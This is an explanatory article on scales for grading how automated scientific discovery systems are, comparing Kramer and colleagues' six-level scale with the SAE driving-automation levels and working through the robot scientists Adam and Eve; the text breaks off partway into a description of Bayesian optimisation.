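# Levels of automation in scientific discovery, and where current systems sit

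## What does it mean to automate part of science?

Automating science means using machines to do work that scientists would otherwise do. The idea is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In the 1960s a group at Stanford University wrote DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from the readings of a chemical instrument. In the 1970s a program called BACON searched tables of measurements for equations and recovered several known laws of physics. People supplied the data for both programs. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), the first AI program to control laboratory equipment directly came in 1990. Researchers have since built systems that choose and run their own experiments. More recent systems, built around language models (programs trained on text that can write, code and follow instructions), also read the literature and draft papers.

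These systems differ greatly in how much they leave to people, and several researchers have proposed scales to describe the difference. The best-defined scale, in *Automated Scientific Discovery* (Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026), has six levels, from no automation to science that needs no human intervention. Using any of these scales requires knowing what there is to automate.

### Six steps and a question about yeast

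Kramer and colleagues divide scientific work into a discovery cycle of six steps: asking a question, forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it, analysing the result and communicating it. They concede that this is simplistic, and real discoveries often break the order. Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, recalls that plastics that conduct electricity came out of a mistake. An intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory used far too much of a chemical and an unexpected thin film formed, so the result came before the question. The order matters less when research goes round the cycle many times, as it usually does. Coley, Eyke and Jensen (2020), in *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I*, therefore treat the old dispute over whether inquiry starts from a hypothesis or an observation as only a dispute about where one enters the cycle.

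The search for a single gene shows what each step involves. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and a gene carries the instructions for making it. Biologists know of reactions in baker's yeast that must have an enzyme, but nobody has found the gene for it. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how Adam, an early robot system, worked on such cases using a method simple enough to follow by hand.

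Research starts with a question. A biologist could find one by reading a map of yeast's chemistry and noticing a reaction with no gene named beside it. A computer can find the same gap by scanning a model of that chemistry for every enzyme without a gene. Suppose it finds the enzyme with the catalogue number 2.6.1.39. The computer has then produced the question of which gene encodes that enzyme, but people chose the form of that question when they decided that missing yeast genes were worth looking for and wrote a model that shows such gaps.

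To form a hypothesis, the biologist reasons that other organisms probably build the same enzyme from a similar gene. The program applies this reasoning by collecting the enzyme's sequences from every other organism in a public database and searching the yeast genome for the closest matches. Each match suggests a hypothesis, such as that the gene YER152C encodes enzyme 2.6.1.39, and one enzyme typically has many candidates.

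Designing the experiment means finding an observable result that would differ if the candidate were right. Yeast that lacks the gene should carry out the reaction poorly, and adding a suitable nutrient to its food should change how well it grows. So the test needs four groups: the strain without the gene and an ordinary strain, each with and without the nutrient. A biologist would choose the nutrient from knowledge of the pathway, while the program derives it from the model. The program then arranges the samples on the plate so that small differences can be distinguished from noise.

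Running the test by hand takes days of filling tiny wells, incubating plates and measuring how cloudy each culture has become, a proxy for growth. Adam's robot arms and liquid handlers could set up to 1,000 such experiments a day, each lasting about four days, while people supplied yeast strains and consumables.

In the analysis, the biologist plots growth curves and checks whether the groups differ by more than chance. Software does the same by smoothing the curves, extracting the growth rate and the delay before growth starts, and comparing the repeats statistically. The result then goes into the model of yeast's chemistry. People still had one advantage at this step, at least in 2010, when Sparkes and colleagues acknowledged that a human more easily notices a flawed plate or one in the wrong slot.

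Last, the biologist writes a paper. Adam's builders had the whole investigation recorded in a formal logical language, as a tree of more than 10,000 linked elements, so that others could see how and why each experiment was done. A language model can now draft the paper too. Kramer and colleagues count communication as part of discovery because a model that its makers cannot communicate to other researchers hardly qualifies as scientific. A practical reason to count it is that published results prompt the next round of questions (Tobias and Wahab, 2025, *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*).

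A laboratory can automate any one of these steps without automating the others. Most laboratories have automated the fourth. A person sets up the robot, the robot moves the liquids, and a person looks at the numbers.

### Automation and autonomy

Such a robot is automated but not autonomous. It carries out a fixed procedure, whereas an autonomous machine selects what to do and adapts when things turn out differently. Coley and colleagues compare a toy slot car, which sets its own speed around a fixed track, with a self-driving car in a city. Each copes with its own surroundings, but the slot car has almost nothing to decide. Because it still decides something, the comparison gives no sharp boundary, and Coley and colleagues say that no precise threshold exists. In intermediate arrangements, a computer narrows the options for a person to choose from, acts once a person has approved, or acts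 and reports afterwards.

They offer questions to ask about any system rather than a threshold. How broad is the goal? How constrained is the range of things the system may try? How does it select experiments, and does its search beat trying everything? Who performs the experiments, and who interprets the results? They add an optional question about whether the outcome contributes to wider knowledge, which concerns impact more than autonomy.

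The answers to these questions are mixed for the yeast example. The system has a narrow goal and is limited to one organism, one type of hypothesis and one type of test. Within those limits, no person has to select, perform or interpret anything, and the sequence search spares the machine from testing every gene. Coley and colleagues observe that experiments are easier to automate when the range of possible experiments is narrower, so a system can run without human help because people have left it few decisions to make.

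Kitano calls Adam and its successor Eve "highly automated, but not autonomous", since humans designed both the problem and the process in detail. King, who led the work on Adam, writes that it discovered new knowledge autonomously. They agree about what Adam did, but disagree about whether choosing well within a problem set by someone else is enough to make a system autonomous.

### What to call the machines

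In a closed loop, the machine uses the results of its experiments to choose the next ones, without a person deciding in between. In the yeast case, the loop closes when the conclusion about one gene changes the model and so changes what the program tests next. Most of the chemistry that Coley and colleagues reviewed in 2020 was open loop. People defined what they wanted, a computer sifted through many candidates, and people tested a few of its suggestions by hand.

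A self-driving laboratory combines automated equipment with an algorithm that chooses, runs and analyses experiments in a closed loop. It is usually used for optimisation, such as finding the temperature and catalyst that give the most product. Tobias and Wahab say that such a laboratory must complete at least one cycle of the scientific method without human help, except to deal with anomalies. They describe most current ones as running several cycles, each informing the next.

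An AI scientist is a system that forms hypotheses, tests them and revises them with some stated degree of autonomy. Kramer and colleagues treat "AI scientist", "robot scientist" and "self-driving lab" as synonyms. King, one of those colleagues, separated the terms a few months later, and his stricter usage is better. An AI scientist in King's sense has to propose explanations and choose experiments that distinguish between rival ones, whereas a self-driving laboratory can find the best temperature for a reaction without any explanation of why it is best.

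A research agent is a language model that plans and carries out many steps of research with software tools: it searches the literature, writes and runs code, analyses the output and drafts a report. It need never touch a test tube. King does not count such a system as an AI scientist merely because a paper comes out at the end; what matters is whether it tested hypotheses and revised them. (The names do not help. One research agent, which automates machine-learning research from the idea to the manuscript, is called The AI Scientist, with capitals.)

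None of these terms covers a program that only predicts. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, and a public database now holds its predictions for more than 200 million proteins. But people defined the problem, fixed the form of the inputs and outputs, selected the training data and decided what would count as success. The program does not choose experiments or use their results to change what it does next. In the yeast example, such a program might strengthen the case for one candidate gene, but people or other machines would still have to do everything else. A good prediction also does not always bring understanding. In a 2023 essay for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, King and Zenil complain that AlphaFold revealed little about how proteins fold.

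### Why anyone wants a scale

Terms like these classify systems by type, but not by how automated they are. Kramer and colleagues list nearly forty projects as robot scientists, in fields from drug discovery to quantum physics, but what people still do differs greatly from one project to another. To address this, King and Zenil adapt the car industry's scale, which grades vehicles from zero to five by how much driving is left to the human. They argue that science is going through a similar transfer of responsibility from people to machines, so progress can be measured by how much responsibility has been transferred. They also say that the levels of a good scale should be easy to assign and should not need constant revision.

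Targets for automation also need a scale. The best known is the Nobel Turing Challenge. Kitano (2016), in *Artificial intelligence to win the Nobel Prize and beyond*, first proposed it for biomedicine alone, as the task of building a system whose discoveries would deserve a Nobel Prize. His 2021 version covers science in general and calls for AI scientists that carry out research autonomously, make major discoveries and "win a Nobel Prize by 2050". The organisers ask for systems that, by the same year, make "Nobel-quality scientific discoveries highly autonomously", as well as the leading human researchers or perhaps better, but they don't require the systems to win the prize. *The Stockholm Declaration on AI for Science*, by King, Kitano and colleagues, repeats the organisers' wording. The prize was always a symbol, and Kitano wants a machine that can produce a continuous flow of discoveries,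 make strategic choices about what to study and explain the value of what it finds.

Whether the target has been met depends largely on what "highly autonomously" means, and people read it differently. The computer scientist Yolanda Gil, in Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* (October 2025), takes it to mean that the system oversees the whole process, including the decision about which questions to answer. ARIA, a British funding agency, has asked for less. In the call for proposals on its *AI Scientist* page, it sought systems that perform the "full end-to-end workflow". Its list runs from "ideation and hypothesis creation" to a written report, with no separate item for choosing the question, so a system could do everything on the list and still not meet Gil's definition. The call drew 245 applications, and ARIA's *AI in Science* page reports that the agency doubled the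 budget to £6 million and funded twelve projects.

Forecasts are similarly imprecise. King, an organiser of the Nobel Turing Challenge, told Scientific American that AI systems would almost certainly become good enough to win Nobel Prizes and that the only question was whether it would take "50 years or 10". By August 2026 he was writing that progress was ahead of schedule. In the Scientific American article, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, accepted that AI can accelerate science but thought it hype to say that human scientists would be unnecessary. The disagreement is partly about skill and partly about independence. The challenge requires both, but a scale of autonomy measures only independence. Kramer and colleagues illustrate the difference with human drivers, who are all autonomous, though very few could win a Formula 1 race. Likewise, a machine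 may make an important discovery under close direction or produce rubbish with full independence.

The third use of levels is to help people decide how closely to watch these systems, since a level of autonomy shows which decisions no person will check unless someone arranges for it. Kitano expects that rising autonomy will require strict ethical rules and their enforcement, because an AI scientist could make harmful discoveries, and he holds the people who run it responsible for the outcome. But the level alone is not enough to decide how much oversight a system needs. A false sentence from a research agent is a nuisance that a reader may catch, whereas a wrong command to a laboratory robot can wreck equipment or create a hazard before anyone reviews it. King therefore wants autonomy reported separately from capability, reliability and risk, and notes that people may keep even a highly capable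 system under close supervision for safety or legal reasons.

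## What are the six levels, and what separates one from the next?

Kramer and colleagues' 2026 scale takes up less than a page of a long survey, much of which is about programs that find equations in data. They give each level a name, a one- or two-line definition and, where they knew of one, an example.

| Level | Name | What machines do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Nothing: this is traditional science, before computers | None given |
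| 1 | Machine assistance | Computers automate one aspect of the work, such as analysing data | Most current uses of machine learning |
| 2 | Partial automation | A machine does one important part of the discovery cycle entirely | AlphaFold 2; real-time weather forecasting |
| 3 | Conditional automation | A machine runs the full discovery cycle, as a closed loop, in a restricted domain | Closed-loop laboratories |
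| 4 | High automation | A machine runs the closed loop in several scientific domains and has a limited ability to set its own goals | No existing system |
| 5 | Full automation | Machines do all of science and need no human intervention | No existing system |

The example at level 1 is machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data. An older version of the scale, in the OECD essay *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science* by King and Zenil, uses the Kepler space telescope as its level 1 example. Kepler's signals are so weak and numerous that astronomers could find few planets in them without a computer, but they still describe the whole problem. At level 2, a machine has to finish a step by itself. In weather forecasting, a computer runs sensor readings through a physical model to produce a forecast almost in real time. People have little to do after they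 design the model.

Kramer and colleagues' table names no level 3 systems. It refers to another table, apparently their list of nearly forty robot scientists. That list gives each entry's discipline and country but not how much of the discovery cycle it automates, and it mixes individual machines with companies and research groups. It is good evidence that level 3 systems exist, but weaker evidence that any particular entry is one. "Full cycle" automation is also limited, because every AI scientist that Kramer and colleagues know of chooses among a few stereotyped types of experiment and does not invent new types.

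The journal accepted the article in December 2025, shortly before publishing it, so the verdict "no existing system" describes the systems of 2025.

### Where the scale came from

Kramer and colleagues attribute the comparison with self-driving cars to King, Peter and Courtney's *Robot scientists* (2023), a chapter in an OECD book. That chapter describes Adam and Eve but not the levels, which appear in King and Zenil's essay in the same book. King is therefore an author of both versions of the scale, which share the same numbering but differ more than that suggests.

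In 2023 only robot scientists had reached level 4, which King and Zenil defined as a closed loop in which the machine generates and explores hypotheses, starting from information and data that people supply. Their level 3 was for machines that choose or build the model that best fits some data, within a set of possible hypotheses that people provide. By 2026 the old level 3 had been dropped, the closed loop had moved down from level 4 to level 3, and the new level 4 required several domains and some goal-setting. The robot scientist Adam therefore moved from level 4 to level 3, although the machine itself had not changed.

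King and Zenil thought that machine learning "arguably" fitted level 2, whereas Kramer and colleagues put most of its uses at level 1. King and Zenil left open whether AlphaFold 2 belonged at level 1, 2 or 3, and Kramer and colleagues put it at level 2. Both groups put weather forecasting at the same level.

The newer version is easier to apply because the older one lists theorem provers (programs that prove mathematical statements) both as possible members of level 3 and as an example of level 4. The newer version also puts the closed loop at level 3, as *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) did earlier on another scale borrowed from cars.

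But the renumbering can mislead anyone who compares forecasts. King and Zenil report that participants in a 2020 workshop on the Nobel Turing Challenge expected level 4 systems to become widespread within 10 to 15 years, and level 5 within 20 to 30. In their essay, level 4 means robot scientists like Adam. A reader who looked up level 4 in the 2026 table would think the workshop had predicted machines that work in several sciences and set some of their own goals. Kramer and colleagues first posted their survey in May 2023 and revised it two years later, so the two versions of the scale also overlap in time, and a level number from those years is ambiguous without its source.

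### The driving levels

Both versions imitate J3016, a standard for cars that the engineering association SAE International first issued in 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts systems by who does the driving, who takes over when something goes wrong, and whether the system works only in certain conditions.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
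|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person who stays ready | Limited |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Any road that a human driver could manage |

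At level 3 the system drives, but a person stays ready to take over. Suppose a car is driving itself through a motorway traffic jam and reaches a crash where the emergency services are sending traffic down an exit. The car signals the person in the driver's seat to take over, who then steers it off the motorway.

At level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. An earlier edition, SAE International's *J3016* (2018), describes a driverless car that may operate only inside a marked area of a city centre. When part of its driving system fails, the car turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help.

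The permitted conditions can be very narrow. Another example in the 2018 edition is a lorry that takes parts from a port to a distribution centre, only by day and on prescribed roads. A level 4 car may also need a driver for part of the journey. If its system works only on motorways, the person behind the wheel is a passenger there but has to drive after the exit.

### Where the match is loose

Kramer and colleagues kept the names of the driving levels almost unchanged, but their definitions match the driving ones only roughly. A level 0 car can have many computers, including one that brakes in an emergency, because J3016 counts only systems that do part of the driving continuously. Level 0 science is done without computers, so hardly any working laboratory is still at that level, and a single computer analysis seems to be enough for level 1.

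A car moves from level 1 to level 2 when it controls both steering and speed instead of only one of them. A scientific system makes the same move when it completes a task that it previously only helped with. A level 2 car also needs a driver who watches the road the whole time, whereas AlphaFold 2 can predict the shape of a protein without anyone watching it.

The scales agree best at level 3, where the machine does the whole job within limits that people set, but Kramer and colleagues don't address failures at this level. If a robot arm drops a plate at midnight, one laboratory might wait until morning for a technician, while another's system clears up the mess and carries on. Both laboratories would be at level 3, although for automated cars this difference would separate level 3 from level 4.

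The laboratory and driving scales differ at level 4. A shuttle confined to one university campus can be a level 4 vehicle if it can bring itself to a safe stop. A laboratory that studied a single class of materials for ten years without requesting help would be at level 4 by the logic of J3016, but it would remain at level 3 on the laboratory scale because it had not left its domain. Goal-setting has no counterpart among the driving levels, since a passenger chooses the destination even at level 5.

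At the top, SAE International removes the restriction on where the car can drive, and Kramer and colleagues remove the people.

The scientific scale changes what it measures as the levels rise. From level 1 to level 3, a system takes over more of the discovery cycle. A level 3 system already performs the whole cycle, so level 4 instead requires a system to work in more domains and have some choice of goals. Level 5 depends on whether anyone still has to intervene. J3016 also changes its criterion, and Takahashi notes in *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation* that it mixes the range of conditions with the degree of automation. But level 4 of the scientific scale adds two requirements at once, whereas J3016 adds one at each step, so it is always clear which one a car has failed to meet.

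Because of this order, breadth and initiative don't raise a system's level until it closes the loop. A program that helps analyse data in twenty sciences is at level 1. One that comes up with its own research questions but leaves the experiments to people can't be above level 2.

### Six questions for placing a system

J3016 includes a flow diagram that sorts driving systems by a series of questions. Kramer and colleagues offer nothing similar, but their definitions reduce to six questions, asked in order:

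1. Does a computer do any of the scientific work? If not, the level is 0.
2. Does a machine carry out at least one important step of the discovery cycle from start to finish? If not, the level is 1.
3. Does it carry out every step, in a closed loop? If not, the level is 2.
4. Does it do this in more than one scientific domain? If not, the level is 3.
5. Does it set any of its own research objectives? If not, the definitions give no clear answer, and level 3 is the cautious one.
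6. Can it do all of science without human intervention? If not, the level is 4; if so, it is 5.

SAE International assigns levels to features rather than to whole vehicles, because the same car may have level 1 cruise control and a level 3 system for traffic jams. Laboratory machines likewise need a level for each mode of operation. Eve, which works on early-stage drug discovery, has several modes, as King, Peter and Courtney explain. In one mode, it tests every compound in a collection without using the results along the way, which is level 2 work. In another, it forms a mathematical rule that predicts a compound's effect from its structure, tests the rule on new compounds and improves it, which is a closed loop and therefore level 3 work.

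It also matters whether the level describes how a system was designed or how it was used. For cars it describes the design, so the manufacturer determines the level, and a driver who neglects to watch the road is still the driver. This makes sense for a product that millions of people will use in the same way, but less sense for a scientific result, where readers want to know who made the decisions. If researchers overruled half of a machine's choices during a study, people were deciding between experiments, whatever the designers had intended.

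Suppose a company builds a machine to find out what makes water-based glues hold wood together. The machine proposes that a certain additive strengthens the joint by slowing the drying. It mixes glues with different amounts of the additive, sticks blocks of wood together, pulls them apart and compares the forces. Then it revises its explanation and chooses the next mixtures. It writes a report once a month. A technician refills the bottles and unblocks the nozzles.

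The computer completes every step of the scientific work here, including generating questions such as whether a particular additive matters, although the company chose the subject. The loop is closed because the results determine the next mixtures and the technician makes no scientific decisions. But the machine works only on glue, so it doesn't meet the criterion of working across domains and is at level 3.

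The answer is less clear if the machine meets only one of the conditions for level 4. Suppose the company adds a growth chamber, and the same software starts running full cycles of experiments on what makes seedlings root faster, a topic the company also chose. Glue and seedlings are surely different domains, but the machine still does not set its own goals. Or suppose instead that the machine works only on glue but detects that some joints change colour under strain, and without being asked, it sets the strength tests aside to find out why. It has now set its own goal, but it still works in only one domain.

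### What the definition of level 4 leaves open

Kramer and colleagues do not say where either of these altered machines belongs. They list several domains and limited goal-setting side by side, which is most naturally read as requiring both for level 4. J3016 supports this reading, since its criteria are minimum capabilities. A car with one ability beyond its level does not move up until it meets the other requirements. On this reading, both machines stay at level 3. That level is a poor fit for the machine that studies glue and seedlings, because it is for systems in a restricted domain. Giving the level together with the level 4 condition that the system meets, as in "level 3, in two domains", would be more informative.

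King, one of the scale's authors, has since given a reason to drop the condition about domains. He wrote in August 2026 that autonomy should be reported separately from generality, meaning the range of domains and forms of knowledge a system can handle. His later scale does not require several domains at level 4. On this view, learning about seedlings would make the glue machine more general but not more autonomous. Deciding to investigate the colour change would make it more autonomous. This is a better account of autonomy, since learning a second subject does not make a person more independent. But dropping the condition would leave level 4 defined only by goal-setting, the vaguer of the two conditions.

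The condition about domains is hard to apply because Kramer and colleagues never define a domain. Their list of robot scientists has separate labels for chemistry, catalysis, materials and metallurgy. If each label is a domain, a chemistry robot could enter a second one by testing a few catalysts. One entry, an autonomous discovery programme at Argonne, a US national laboratory, is already labelled "Materials/Biology", yet they find no existing system at level 4. The labels may not be meant as domains, or the programme may have separate machines for each field or lack goal-setting. If a domain is instead as broad as physics or biology, the condition is much harder to meet.

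The word "limited" sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for goal-setting. The glue machine might choose which of forty additives to test first, decide to study how joints age as well as how strong they are, or decide to switch from glue to paint. Choosing an additive is only a step towards the company's objective, and every level 3 system makes choices like it. Switching to paint looks like real goal-setting, perhaps more than "limited" allows. Studying how joints age falls in between, and two careful people could disagree about whether it puts the machine above level 3. The boundary is unclear partly because asking a question is already a step in the discovery cycle, so a level 3 machine must ask questions of some kind, and Kramer and colleagues do not say when a question is large enough to count as a goal.

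Level 5 has a similar but smaller gap. In their abstract, Kramer and colleagues define it as no human intervention "in the production of scientific knowledge". Refilling bottles presumably doesn't count as intervention, and King and Zenil had already made an exception for consumables when they placed robot scientists at their level 4. It is harder to say whether a technician intervenes by noticing that a force sensor is giving false readings and replacing it, because without the repair the machine would have reached false conclusions.

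### Autonomy without skill

Kramer and colleagues deliberately left the quality of the machine's science out of the six questions. They treat skill as a separate matter, which is the point of their comparison with Formula 1 drivers, so they describe level 5 as only one step towards the Nobel Turing Challenge.

The older version of the scale mixed autonomy with performance. King and Zenil expected a level 5 system to be "equivalent, if not superior, to a human scientist", but the newer definition drops this requirement. Takahashi also treats autonomy as independent of performance. AlphaFold 2, for example, is only at level 2, even though King counts it among the most visible successes of AI in science.

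However, the comparison with drivers implies a minimum level of skill that the scientific scale does not require. Human drivers normally have to pass a test before they may drive alone, and under J3016 a car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop to qualify for level 4. As the scientific levels are defined, the glue machine could misread every result, choose its next mixtures based on those misreadings and remain at level 3.

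## What separates partial automation from a closed loop?

The glue machine is at level 3 because its results determine which mixture it makes next, however badly it misreads them. AlphaFold 2 is at level 2 because no results come back to it. This difference suggests testing any system by asking whether the opposite result in its last experiment would have changed what it did next, without a person stepping in.

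### What AlphaFold 2 leaves to people

Suppose a biologist wants a drug that blocks an enzyme in a parasite. She gives AlphaFold 2 the enzyme's sequence, and the program predicts its shape with no further help. Kramer and colleagues count this as full automation of an important part of the discovery cycle, though they don't say which of the six steps it covers. The prediction may replace an experiment, since the alternative is to crystallise the protein and measure it with X-rays. It may also be a hypothesis for somebody to check.

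The biologist does everything else. She chose the parasite and the enzyme, and she searches the predicted shape for a pocket that a small molecule might fill, picks some molecules, tests them and interprets the results. If none of them works, she may suspect that the pocket closes up inside a living cell, but her results don't update AlphaFold 2, which will predict much the same shape if she enters the same sequence again.

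Automating more steps closes the loop only if the results guide the next experiments. In *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II*, Coley, Eyke and Jensen (2020) omitted from their table of leading examples most open-loop studies, which end once chemists have tested a program's suggestions. They regard repeated testing as what distinguishes autonomous work from "merely" automated calculation.

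Feedback without automation isn't enough for a closed loop either. In one study in the table, chemists searched for molecules that block thrombin, an enzyme in blood clotting. An algorithm generated each new batch of candidates from the best of the previous batch, but the chemists made and tested the molecules by hand, for 20 rounds. The results determined the next experiments, but no machine ran them, so the study can't be above level 2.

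### Yeast's chemistry written as logic

King's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales studied yeast genes with two machines that combine feedback with automated experiments. The first, reported in 2004, was a partly manual robot, and the second was Adam. Both reasoned from a model of yeast's chemistry written in Prolog, a programming language made of logical statements. In Scientific American, King gives a typical statement, that the gene ARO3 encodes a certain enzyme. Related statements give the reaction that the enzyme speeds up and the molecules that go in and come out. The 2004 model held about ten reactions, all from the pathway that makes the aromatic amino acids, which are a few of the building blocks of proteins. Adam's model covered about 1,200 genes and 800 small molecules.

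Together the statements form a network of one-way reactions that turn some molecules into others. The program predicts that yeast will grow if it can find a route through the network from the nutrients in the dish to every molecule on a list of those the cell has to make. Deleting a gene removes a reaction, and if no other route exists, the program predicts no growth. This is deduction, which goes from a cause to its effect.

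Forming a hypothesis requires abduction, which is reasoning from an effect back to a possible cause. *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) illustrates this with tryptophan, an amino acid. A cell that grows must be able to make tryptophan. This cell does not grow, so perhaps it cannot make tryptophan. The inference is logically invalid because the cell could have failed to grow for some other reason, so the machine needs an experiment to test it.

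*Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, a set of lecture slides (Craven, 2009), gives an example of the two kinds of inference working together. Yeast without the gene YPR060C fails to grow on a basic food that supports ordinary yeast. The gene must therefore encode an enzyme for some necessary reaction, and each candidate reaction gives a hypothesis. Adding a molecule called chorismate does not restore growth, so the broken step comes after chorismate. Adding prephenate, the next molecule in the chain, does restore growth, so the step comes before prephenate. The only remaining hypothesis is that the gene encodes the enzyme that turns chorismate into prephenate.

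### Which test should come first?

In that case, testing two nutrients was enough to answer the question, but the machine has to choose which nutrient to test first, and prices vary. In the 2004 work, the most expensive cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest.

Suppose four hypotheses about a gene are equally likely and two tests are available. Test A costs 1 and would distinguish the first hypothesis from the other three. Test B costs 2 and would split the hypotheses into two pairs. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, so four equally likely hypotheses amount to 2 bits. Test B always leaves two hypotheses, or 1 bit, so it yields 1 bit of information. Test A has a one in four chance of settling the question and a three in four chance of leaving three hypotheses, which amount to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. On average it leaves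 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so it yields 0.81 bits.

| Test | How it splits the hypotheses | Expected information | Cost | Information per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One against three | 0.81 bits | 1 | 0.81 |
| B | Two against two | 1 bit | 2 | 0.5 |

A machine chooses B if it ranks possible next tests by how much information each would provide, but A if it divides that information by the test's price.

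Both measures look only one test ahead. King's group wanted the lowest total bill for reaching an answer, including tests still to come. Calculating the best sequence exactly is impractical for large problems, since the computing time can grow explosively with the number of hypotheses and tests. Their program therefore used an approximation:

estimated total cost = *C* + *p* × *m* × *J*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *m* × *J*₂

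Here *C* is the price of the test being considered, *p* is its probability of a positive result, and *m* is the average price of the other tests. *J*₁ and *J*₂ estimate how many more tests the machine will need after a positive result and after a negative one. To get them, the program takes −log₂ of the probability of each surviving hypothesis, rounds it up to a whole number of tests and averages over the hypotheses. It then runs the test with the lowest estimated total price.

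In the example, suppose the probabilities of the surviving hypotheses are rescaled to add up to one, and let *m* be the average cost of the other tests. Test A costs 1 and leaves a 0.75 chance that three hypotheses remain, which would take about two more tests to resolve, so the estimated total is 1 + 1.5*m*. Test B costs 2 and always requires one more test, so its total is 2 + *m*. The totals are equal when *m* is 2. If *m* is 1, starting with A is cheaper (2.5 versus 3), and if *m* is 5, starting with B is cheaper (7 versus 8.5). A cheap test that reveals little is therefore a good start only when the follow-up tests are also cheap.

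The probabilities change as results come in. According to Craven, the program rates each hypothesis by how compactly it explains the observations so far, and it adds up the ratings of the hypotheses that predict growth to find the probability of growth in the next test. The program drops hypotheses that contradict the data. A different result would have left different hypotheses and so led to a different next test, as a closed loop requires.

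### The 2004 comparison

Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes how the group tested this rule on a problem whose answer biologists already knew. The robot had eight yeast strains, each missing one gene, and had to work out which enzyme the missing gene encodes. It could add any one or two of nine nutrients, which gave 45 possible tests per strain and 360 in all. Running every test would have taken more than 180 days, but the researchers allowed only five rounds, or ten days. They compared the expected-cost rule with choosing tests at random and with always choosing the cheapest remaining test.

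King, Whelan and colleagues (2004) found in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* that the rule cut costs a hundredfold compared with random choice and threefold compared with cheapest-first. The threefold saving is better evidence of the value of the reasoning. Nine of the 45 tests for each strain contain phosphoenolpyruvate, the most expensive nutrient. Random choice selects one of them about one time in five, so merely avoiding them would save a great deal. Cheapest-first already avoids them, so to beat it the program had to identify cheap tests that were not worth running.

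*Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* describes a later simulation in which a program had to recover gene functions that researchers had hidden in a model of a whole bacterium's chemistry. The program achieved a tenfold saving over choosing experiments at random. The size of such a saving depends on how much the prices of experiments vary and how wasteful the strategy used for comparison is.

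The group also gave the problem to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists, and found no significant difference between the robot and the best of them in the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy. With only nine people, this is weak evidence that the robot was as good as an expert, but it suggests that the robot was not much worse.

With the nine available nutrients, no strategy could identify a single enzyme for five of the eight genes, and for two of those five, four enzymes remained possible. The researchers counted these unresolved sets as the correct solutions because no available test could narrow them further.

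### What Adam found

The 2004 robot was not fully automatic. People moved its plates in and out of the incubators, and a technician carried out several other steps following the system's instructions. The robot also rediscovered facts biologists already knew. King's group commissioned Adam to overcome both limitations, at a planned cost of £450,000 for the hardware.

Moving from ten reactions to the whole of yeast's known chemistry made purely logical hypothesis formation too slow, so Adam found its candidate genes with the search for similar sequences described earlier. It also chose experiments differently. The *Supporting Online Material* for the 2009 results reports that Adam looked for nutrients within two reactions of the missing enzyme and checked which of them it had in stock. It then filled a 96-well plate with 24 copies of each combination of strain and food. This rule does not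 weigh cost against information or use earlier results.

Adam showed most clearly that it could close the loop in a separate exercise, when its builders had it repeat the 2004 problem and it did slightly better than the first robot. Later accounts tend to merge this exercise with the study that produced Adam's best-known discoveries. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, for example, describes Adam as searching for genes of unknown enzymes within the aromatic amino acid pathway, but that pathway was the subject of the repeat exercise. Adam does belong at level 3, but it did not make its best-known discoveries by selecting experiments by expected cost.

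Those discoveries came from 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes. Adam made more than 6.6 million measurements of growth. For each hypothesis it estimated how often shuffled data would show as clear a difference in how the altered and ordinary strains responded to a nutrient. (King writes that Adam revised the probabilities of its hypotheses, but this figure measures the strength of the evidence, which is not the same as the probability that a hypothesis is true.)

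Adam's builders reported that 12 of 20 hypotheses had no previous support and passed the usual 5 per cent threshold. Of the other eight, six already had strong support in scientific literature that was missing from Adam's database, one was probably wrong, and one did not reach the threshold. Kramer and colleagues' survey credits Adam with six genes, which does not match the original count of new results.

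The six hypotheses with earlier support were an accidental check on Adam's method, because other researchers had already established the links it proposed. For one of the six, Adam's own evidence was too weak to pass the threshold. Adam also concluded, probably wrongly, that the gene BCY1 encodes an enzyme called glutaminase. All 11 nutrients it tried affected growth as that hypothesis predicted, but biologists had good evidence that BCY1 helps to control other enzymes, which could explain the same pattern. Adam's model included no control mechanisms, so the program could not consider that explanation, and more experiments of the same kind would probably have increased its confidence in the wrong answer.

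Adam's builders checked one group of its results more directly, those linking three genes, including YER152C, to enzyme 2.6.1.39. They purified the three proteins, measured their activity, and found that all three could carry out the reaction. Biologists had studied the enzyme since the 1950s without settling which genes encode it, partly because yeast often has several genes with overlapping functions. Deleting one such gene slows growth only slightly, so detecting the effect takes repeated measurements, a task well suited to a robot.

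### Searching without an explanation

Unlike Adam, its successor Eve helps drug researchers find which of thousands of compounds act against a target, before they ask why. In its closed-loop mode, Eve uses Gaussian process regression to learn how a compound's structure relates to its activity. For each untested compound, this method predicts the activity and estimates the prediction's uncertainty, which is larger the less the compound resembles those already tested.

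Eve then has to balance exploiting, which means testing compounds that already look good, against exploring, which means testing compounds it has little data on. If it only exploits, it may use all its tests on slight variations of one mediocre compound, and if it only explores, it may learn a lot about the collection without ever settling on a drug.

Many self-driving laboratories strike this balance by Bayesian optimisation, which repeats four steps:

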